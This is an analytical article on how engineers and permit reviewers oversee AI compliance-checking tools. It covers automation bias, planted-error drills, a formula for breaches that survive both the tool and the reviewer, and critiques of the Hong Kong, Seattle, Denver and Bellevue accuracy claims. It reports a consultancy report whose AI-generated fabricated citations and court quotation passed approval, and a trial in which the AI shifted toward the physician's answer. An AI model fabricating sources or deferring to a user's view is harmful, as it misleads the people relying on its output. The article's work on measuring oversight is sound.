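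For engineers, the larger risk may be that junior staff never acquire the skill. They have traditionally learned where to find exceptions in specifications by searching for them. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed people in the audit profession about the same problem and found firms controlling where staff use AI and giving early-career auditors extra training. The firms intend these steps to prevent a loss of skill, but the study did not measure whether they work.

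### Fabrications that passed approval

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

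Deloitte reviewed the report and the client accepted it without either catching the false references, although anyone could have found them by looking up each title. In NSPE's ethics case about the groundwater plans, the engineer who sealed the plans also missed the errors, and the client discovered them.

Surveys suggest that many organisations don't review all AI-generated content. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27 percent of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all of its content before use. A similar share said staff check a fifth of it or less. In another survey, reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26 percent of respondents said AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience.

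These surveys rely on what people know about and are willing to admit. Public scandals are also a biased sample of the errors that get through. An outsider can look up a reference and find that it was invented, but a report that leaves out an exception looks complete. A list of known incidents will therefore contain many fabrications and few omissions, even if omissions are more common.

### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

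One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* cites experimental evidence that this kind of deliberate friction reduces over-reliance. But it doesn't always work. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They relied on wrong advice about as much as people who had seen the AI's suggestion from the start, perhaps because the explanation was persuasive.

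In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4, whether it matters if physicians see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent on the diagnostic cases, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75 percent. The group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

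This result is weak evidence against judging first, because the AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. The trial measured average accuracy, whereas sign-off is meant for cases where the tool is wrong. When physicians had answered first, scores on their final decisions, made with the AI's help, rose in 36 percent of cases but fell in 8 percent.

Physicians who answered first took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others, though this difference too could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

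The AI also leaned towards the physician's answer when it received that answer first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 percent when the AI did. A firm that wants two separate opinions should therefore run the tool before the engineer enters anything, and hide the result until the engineer has entered their own findings.

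Most of the time in document review goes to searching, because an engineer can't judge an item without finding the clause and the evidence. A faster alternative would be to have the engineer list the requirements they expect for a door or a pump before opening the tool's report. Any requirement on the list but missing from the report is a possible omission. This takes minutes per item type instead of hours per drawing, though nobody seems to have measured how many omissions it would catch.

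### Planted errors

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose reliance drills, in which organisations deliberately put mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff notice. They argue that these drills should become standard practice but do not report a measured effect.

Planted errors could show the firm which reviewers, and which kinds of error, need attention. Reviewers would also encounter errors more often, which the visual search experiments suggest should keep them more alert.

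Changing a fail to a pass in the report tests whether the reviewer catches errors of commission. To test for omissions, the firm would have to delete a correct finding and see whether the reviewer finds the breach unaided. The second test is harder and probably more revealing, because the reviewer has to search for the breach.

Drills take reviewers' time, and they can damage trust if staff feel the firm is trying to catch them out. A planted pass that nobody removes could also end up in the approved record. The firm needs a separate list of every planted error and a step that restores the true finding before anyone releases the document.

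### Warnings and forced inspection

Another approach is to direct reviewers' attention to doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average from three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

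If the two physician trials are comparable, the gain would offset about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the 2025 trial. The gain came from a package of measures, so it isn't clear how much the traffic light contributed. The light also depends on the three models detecting the error, and models that work from the same evidence may all miss it. A wrong green light could then make the engineer look even less closely.

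The tool could also withhold its verdict when it is unsure. Jabbour and colleagues tested a form of this with a group of clinicians, hiding the system's wrong predictions and displaying a message that it deferred to them. The clinicians' accuracy partly recovered, but they failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than when they had no AI. This happened even though each had ticked a box confirming that the hidden prediction could be either that the patient had the condition or that they did not. Clinicians who had not used AI in their practice were particularly affected.

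In document review, the equivalent message is a query. If engineers react as these clinicians did, some will treat a query as a sign that nothing is wrong. The firm could guard against this by blocking approval until someone has recorded how they settled each query.

Forced inspection goes further by requiring the engineer to read the evidence on the page before confirming a verdict. The research on explanations suggests this should work best where the evidence is quick to check. At 30 seconds an item, inspecting the evidence for 500 verdicts would take a little over four hours, and items without a verdict would still go unchecked.

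### Rotation

Rotation can mean moving people between projects, so that nobody grows used to one tool's output, or having each person regularly review a document without the tool. Reviewing without the tool addresses loss of skill more directly, because it gives engineers practice at searching. It also produces an independent set of findings that the firm can compare with the tool's. None of the experiments above tested either version, so the case for rotation rests only on reasoning about how it would work.

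Suppose a full manual review takes eight hours and a review with the tool takes three. If engineers do one review in ten by hand to stay in practice, the average rises from 3 hours to 3.5, or about 17 percent. A firm could limit the extra time by choosing short submittals for manual review, but its engineers would then get the least practice on the long, cross-referenced documents where the tool is most likely to miss something.

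## What gets past both safeguards, and how to measure it

The number of breaches that get past both a tool and its reviewer depends on three rates that a firm can measure. Published trials usually report instead how often the reviewer agreed with the tool, which can be high even when both miss many breaches.

### The survival formula

Suppose a set of deliverables contains some real non-compliances. The tool reports a share $r$ of them, which is its recall. The reviewer keeps a share $k$ of the reported breaches and wrongly dismisses the rest. Of the breaches that the tool passed or never examined, the reviewer catches a share $c$. The share that survives both safeguards is

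$$(1-r)(1-c)+r(1-k)$$

The left-hand term covers breaches that both the tool and the reviewer missed, and the right-hand term covers breaches that the tool found and the reviewer dismissed. With 100 breaches, $r=0.75$, $c=0.40$ and $k=0.96$, the tool misses 25 and the reviewer catches 10 of those, leaving 15. The tool reports the other 75 and the reviewer dismisses 3 of them, so 18 breaches get through in total. False alarms don't appear in the formula, but they use up the reviewer's time, which can lower both $c$ and $k$.

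The share of breaches that engineers find without a tool is almost certainly too optimistic an estimate of $c$. Reviewers who see "pass" tend to search less, and a breach the tool missed, such as one in a footnote to a crowded table, is probably harder than average for a person to find too. If an engineer working alone finds 80 percent of breaches, 20 in 100 survive. If $c$ were also 0.8, with the same tool and no wrong dismissals, only 5 would survive.

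If $c$ is 0.5, 12 or 13 breaches go uncaught. If it is 0.2, 20 go uncaught, the same number as without the tool. Below 0.2, the engineer would catch more breaches working alone. A firm therefore has to measure $c$ while its engineers are using the tool.

### The Hong Kong pilot

In *From Retrieval to Verification*, engineers at Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (Lau, Chit and colleagues, 2026) report results from a pilot on ten live repair and alteration projects. The projects' submittals averaged 82 pages of catalogues, data sheets, test certificates and declarations.

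The system runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on the organisation's own computers. It compares the general specification with the project's own, proposes which requirement prevails where the two conflict, and asks an engineer to confirm. The confirmed requirements become a checklist. For each requirement, the system searches the submittal, extracts the relevant value, compares it with the limit and marks the requirement pass, fail or query. It highlights the evidence on the page, and the engineer confirms or changes each verdict.

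This design addresses several weaknesses of simpler tools, including how they handle order of precedence. During the pilot, the system checked 63 submittals against about 25 rules each, and engineers changed 189 of the 1,575 verdicts (12 percent). Lau and colleagues report that average review time fell 70.9 percent, from 52.5 minutes to 15.3.

The 52.5 minutes is the midpoint of a range of 40 to 65 minutes in the organisation's records, so it equals the true average only if the times were spread evenly around it. The cut would be 62 percent measured from 40 minutes and 76 percent measured from 65, which is still large. The more important limitation is that the manual times come from earlier reviews. A manual review of the same 63 submittals would also have produced a separate list of breaches to compare with the tool's.

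The new review takes about 37 seconds per verdict (15.3 minutes for 25 verdicts), including the machine's processing time, compared with 126 seconds before. If processing took 5 of the 15.3 minutes, the engineer had about 25 seconds per verdict. That is long enough to look at a highlighted value, but not to search 82 pages for evidence that contradicts it.

#### Where the precision and recall come from

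Lau and colleagues report a precision of 0.825 and a recall of 0.761 for the tool. They calculated both from the overrides, assuming that 30 percent of the checks involved a real breach, and that 60 percent of the overrides corrected a missed non-compliance while the other 40 percent corrected a false alarm.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 30% of 1,575 | 472 |
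| Breaches the tool missed and an engineer caught | 60% of 189 | 113 |
| False alarms an engineer corrected | 40% of 189 | 76 |
| Breaches the tool reported | 472 − 113 | 359 |
| Precision | 359 / (359 + 76) | 0.825 |
| Recall | 359 / 472 | 0.761 |

The 30 percent figure has some support, because engineers confirmed 472 non-compliant items. Lau and colleagues give no count for the 60/40 split, although they could have sorted the 189 overrides by hand, because their system required a written reason for each one. A 40/60 split would raise recall to 0.84 and lower precision to 0.78. An 80/20 split would give recall of 0.68 and precision of 0.89. Any two-way split also leaves out some overrides, because an engineer who changes a query to a pass has corrected neither a missed breach nor a false alarm.

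A better count of the overrides still would not give the true recall, because the calculation includes only the missed breaches that an engineer noticed. If the tool passed a breach and the engineer approved the pass, the verdict counts as correct. If the engineers had approved all 1,575 verdicts without reading them, the agreement rate and the calculated recall would both have been 100 percent.

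#### How many breaches the pilot could have missed

The pilot cannot show what share of the tool's misses the engineers caught, so the table below is hypothetical and shows what different shares would imply. It keeps the 60/40 split, assumes that engineers never dismissed a real breach, and covers only breaches of rules on the checklist.

| Share of the tool's misses that engineers caught | Breaches that survived | The tool's true recall | Share of the 1,103 accepted items that were breaches |
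|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 0.74 | 1% |
| 75% | 38 | 0.70 | 3% |
| 50% | 113 | 0.61 | 10% |
| 25% | 339 | 0.44 | 31% |

The 50 percent row assumes that engineers caught half of the tool's misses. They caught 113, so another 113 would have survived. The true number of breaches would be 585 instead of 472, and the tool's recall would be 359/585, or about 0.61. The surviving 113 would be 19 percent of all breaches, which matches the formula's 0.386 × 0.5.

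All four rows are consistent with the same 189 overrides. The last row is hard to believe, since it would mean half of all checks involved a breach, but the published results give no basis for choosing among the other three.

The system classed 103 of the 472 confirmed items as critical, a category that includes missing safety certificates and failures to meet statutory limits. If the same proportion of the 113 hidden breaches were critical, there would be about 25 of them.

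The catch rate could be fairly low, because engineers had to justify changing a verdict but not confirming one, which tends to discourage corrections. Lau and colleagues also report that most of the misses they know about were in complex, nested tables, which are tiring to read. But these were working engineers on live projects, and the evidence was highlighted for them, so the rate could also be well above half.

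Lau and colleagues also plan to use the overrides to refine the system. This should help with the kinds of mistakes engineers already notice, but a breach that everyone overlooks leaves no override to learn from.

### Accuracy claims for permit tools

For permit tool figures too, readers need to know who decided the right answers, whether those people had seen the tool's result, and which items the percentage leaves out.

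#### Seattle's 87 and 92 percent

DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that in Seattle's trial of CivCheck, the tool showed 87 percent accuracy in finding completeness issues and 92 percent in assessing design compliance. The city's own summary, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), also calls both figures "accuracy", but the counts in the full pilot report show that they measure different things.

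The 87 percent comes from 29 applications that staff had already screened. Staff had found 90 reasons for rejection, and the trial had set up checks for 55 of them. The tool found 48 of those 55, so 87 percent is its recall on the checks chosen for the trial, measured against what staff had found. Measured against all 90 reasons, its recall was 53 percent.

The lower figure is closer to what an applicant would experience. According to the city's summary, pre-screening removes a whole review cycle only if it catches every correction, so coverage matters as much as accuracy.

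Clariti, the vendor, credits the tool with finding 83 of the 90 reasons in *How Seattle is Using AI to Address the Root Cause*. Since 48 plus 35 is 83, Clariti seems to have counted the untested reasons as successes. It also reports 1,626 days saved across 29 applications and an average of 81.3 days per permit, but 1,626 divided by 29 is about 56. The 81.3 figure comes from dividing by 20.

The 92 percent comes from 57 applications in active plan review. Reviewers did their normal review, then looked at CivCheck's pass or fail verdict for each configured check. This order strengthens the trial because the reviewers had searched the plans before the tool could influence them. Over 1,262 checks, the tool's verdict matched the reviewer's final decision 91.7 percent of the time. In 6.4 percent of checks, the tool passed something that the reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9 percent it failed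 something that the reviewer approved.

The city also used a looser measure that counted reviewers' silence as implied agreement. Reviewers left feedback on 86 checks and none on the other 1,176. But if the percentages above cover all 1,262 checks, the tool and the reviewers disagreed on about 105, so at least 19 disagreements drew no feedback and were wrongly counted as agreement.

The agreement rate also does not give the tool's recall, because recall depends on how many of the 1,262 checks involved a real breach. The 6.4 percent amounts to about 81 missed corrections. If reviewers had wanted corrections in 30 percent of the checks, or about 379, the tool would have found 79 percent of them. At 10 percent, or about 126, it would have found 36 percent. In that case, a program that passed every item without reading the plans would have agreed with the reviewers 90 percent of the time.

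The reviewers' decisions are also an imperfect answer key, because a breach that both the reviewer and the tool missed counts as agreement. CivCheck adjusted its checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations. That is a sensible way to set up a product, but it means that part of the improvement came from fitting the tool to these particular reviewers. A firm comparing products should ask for results on applications that nobody used for tuning.

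#### Denver's 99 percent

According to Colorado Politics, a Denver permitting official told a council committee that results in other places using such tools included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" and up to 70 percent less reviewer time. Seattle was one of the places named, but its own figure for agreement was 92 percent.

The article gives no method for the 99 percent figure, and a search found no test behind it. The 70 percent figure matches the cut in residential review time in Clariti's *Honolulu, HI, Cuts Review Times by 70% with CivCheck's AI Plan Review*, but that case study has no accuracy figure. Nieto (2025) claims 97 percent accuracy on code interpretation in a post for Clariti, *What Early Adopters Are Learning About AI Plan Review*. Her post also includes a 99 percent figure, but that is the share of relevant code books the product covers.

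Clariti's product page, *Guided AI Plan Review Software*, claims even higher accuracy, "98%+", and attributes it to an applicant or staff member verifying each step and being able to override it. If the figure describes results after those corrections, it measures the tool and its users together, so a city cannot use it to estimate how much its staff would have to catch. It would also count unnoticed errors as successes. Applicants are an especially weak check on wrong passes because they want their plans to pass.

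The phrase "alignment with reviewer expectations" could describe several different tests. Reviewers might have judged the plans before seeing the tool's answers, as in Seattle, or confirmed answers already on screen, as in Hong Kong. They might also have said in a survey that the output was roughly what they expected. Until someone publishes the method, a city can't use the 99 percent figure to decide how closely to check the tool's work.

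Denver's own measurements are unlikely to show whether errors are getting past both safeguards. The city plans to track the number of review cycles and the share of projects accepted in the first round, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting reports that applicants who used the tool saved an average of 40.5 days. All of these numbers can improve because reviewers let more errors through, as well as because plans get better.

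#### A replay of past permits in Bellevue

Bellevue tested a different company's tool, from Govstream.ai, by running it on old applications. City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue's Permitting System* (2026) reports that the tool identified 96 percent of the required documents in a replay of 276 residential permits from 2025. A replay takes few resources, and the tool's output can't sway reviewers because they have already made their decisions.

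The replay also produced the "67% today" in the same case study's headline, where it appears as the current share of applications complete on first submission, up from 22 percent. The figure estimates what the share would have been if applicants had used the tool, and real applicants may ignore some of its prompts.

If each application needed ten documents and errors were independent, 96 percent accuracy per document would give about 66 percent accuracy per application ($0.96^{10}$), close to the 67 percent observed. The test checked only whether the right documents were present, so a drainage plan with the wrong pipe size would count as correctly supplied.

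### Planting defects in deliverables

A firm can measure all three rates in the survival formula most directly by putting known breaches into deliverables before the tool reads them. Altering the tool's report instead would test only the reviewer. The firm could copy old submittals that have already passed careful review and have an experienced engineer introduce faults into the copies, such as a galvanized support where the project specification requires stainless steel. The reviewers then work through the copies among their ordinary submittals, without knowing which contain planted faults.

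Suppose the firm plants 200 breaches.

| Stage | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports a planted breach | 150 of 200 | $r=0.75$ |
| The engineer keeps the finding | 147 of 150 | $k=0.98$ |
| The engineer catches a breach that the tool missed | 15 of 50 | $c=0.30$ |
| The breach survives both | 38 of 200 | 19% |

The estimate of $c$ rests on only 50 cases, because it can use only breaches that the tool missed. The engineer caught 15 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. A better tool makes $c$ harder to estimate, because it leaves fewer misses to study. The firm can get more misses by including more of the faults that the tool tended to miss in earlier tests, as long as it doesn't use the same selection to estimate $r$.

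The result depends on how realistic the planted faults are. Engineers who invent breaches tend to choose obvious ones, such as a wrong material or a dimension below the limit. Real submittals also contain omissions, expired certificates, values that fail only because of a footnote, and breaches of requirements that no checklist includes. The best source of realistic faults is the firm's own record of breaches found late, during installation or after handover.

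#### What zero misses can show

A vendor or a firm may report that a test with planted defects produced no misses at all. That is encouraging, but it does not mean that the true miss rate is zero. If each breach has a probability $p$ of getting through, and the breaches are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

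$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996.

| Planted defects, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

With 30 planted defects and no misses, nearly one breach in ten could still be getting through. To show that fewer than one in a hundred get through, the firm needs to plant about 300 defects and catch them all. With 100 planted defects, a single miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 3.0 to about 4.7 percent.

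The limit applies only to the kinds of breach in the test. A set of 30 might contain just five that depend on a table footnote. Catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45 percent for footnotes, which is very little reassurance about a kind of error that the firm already has reason to worry about. (The shortcut of $3/n$ would give 60 percent here, because it is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

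### Blind second review of accepted items

Planted defects show how the safeguards handle faults that somebody thought of. To find out how many real breaches get through, a firm can have another engineer review a random sample of the items that the tool and the first engineer accepted. The second engineer gets the submittal and the contract documents, but not the verdict or the highlighted evidence. The firm should also mix in some items that failed the original review, so that the second engineer can't assume everything has already passed.

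The Hong Kong pilot shows how much checking this might take. After the engineers' changes, 1,103 of its 1,575 checks stood as compliant. Suppose the department had sampled 200 of them. If half the breaches the tool missed had also got past the engineers, the sample would contain about 20. Finding 20 would put the total among the 1,103 items at roughly 70 to 165, while finding none would put it below about 17, or 1.5 percent.

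At the old pace of 126 seconds per check, a second review of 200 checks would take seven hours, less than a fifth of the 39 hours that Lau and colleagues estimate the tool saved over the pilot. The review would also distinguish a tool that misses a quarter of breaches from one that misses nearly two fifths.

Checking 25 rules in each of eight whole submittals gives the same number of checks as reviewing 200 scattered items, and it may be easier because the engineer opens each file only once. An engineer who reads the whole package can also notice a requirement missing from the tool's checklist, which nobody would find by rechecking the checklist items. But errors tend to cluster. One badly scanned certificate may cause five misses in a single submittal, so eight submittals give a less certain estimate than 200 items from all 63 submittals.

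The second engineer will miss some breaches too, so the count is a minimum. If engineers find 80 percent of planted defects in this kind of review, finding 20 breaches would suggest that about 25 are present. Some disagreements will arise because two competent engineers read the same clause differently. A third engineer should settle those without knowing which answer came from the tool. The firm can then record them separately, because they are more a sign of an unclear specification than of a careless review.

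### Estimating the breaches that nobody found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two independent reviews to estimate how many breaches both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

For document review, two engineers examine the same deliverables separately. If one finds $n_1$ breaches, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

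$$N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose each engineer finds 62 breaches and 50 are on both lists. The second engineer found 50 of the 62 the first found, or 81 percent. If that engineer also found 81 percent of all the breaches, the total is 62/0.81, or about 77. Together they found 62 + 62 − 50, or 74 different breaches, so they missed about 3.

This calculation assumes that one engineer's finding a breach doesn't make the other any more or less likely to find it. In practice, some breaches are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. Suppose there were 100 breaches, of which 60 were easy and 40 hard, and each engineer found 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. Each would find 54 easy breaches and 8 hard ones, 62 in all. About 50 would be on both lists, the same as before. The formula would still give an estimate of 3 remaining breaches, when the real number was 26.

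Shared difficulty therefore makes the estimate too low. A firm can reduce this error by making separate estimates for easy and hard kinds of breach, if the engineers' lists overlap enough within each group. But if one engineer concentrates on electrical requirements and the other on corrosion, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

A tool can serve as one of the two reviewers, but only if the engineer hasn't seen its findings. The Hong Kong results don't meet this condition because every engineer started from the tool's verdicts. Seattle's intake trial comes closer because staff had screened the 29 applications before CivCheck processed them. Staff had found 55 reasons for rejection within the trial's scope, and the tool found 48 of these. Its only extra findings were four missing surveys that staff had deliberately waived. Since the tool found nothing valid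 that staff had overlooked, the formula gives 55 × 48 / 48, or 55, which implies that staff had missed nothing.

That result is plausible for completeness checks, where the question is often whether a form is in the file. But staff also decided whether the tool's extra flags were valid, and both staff and the tool could have missed a document whose absence was hard to recognise. In submittals full of nested tables, people and models probably struggle with the same pages, so a firm should treat a low estimate of breaches as a likely minimum and check it with planted defects.
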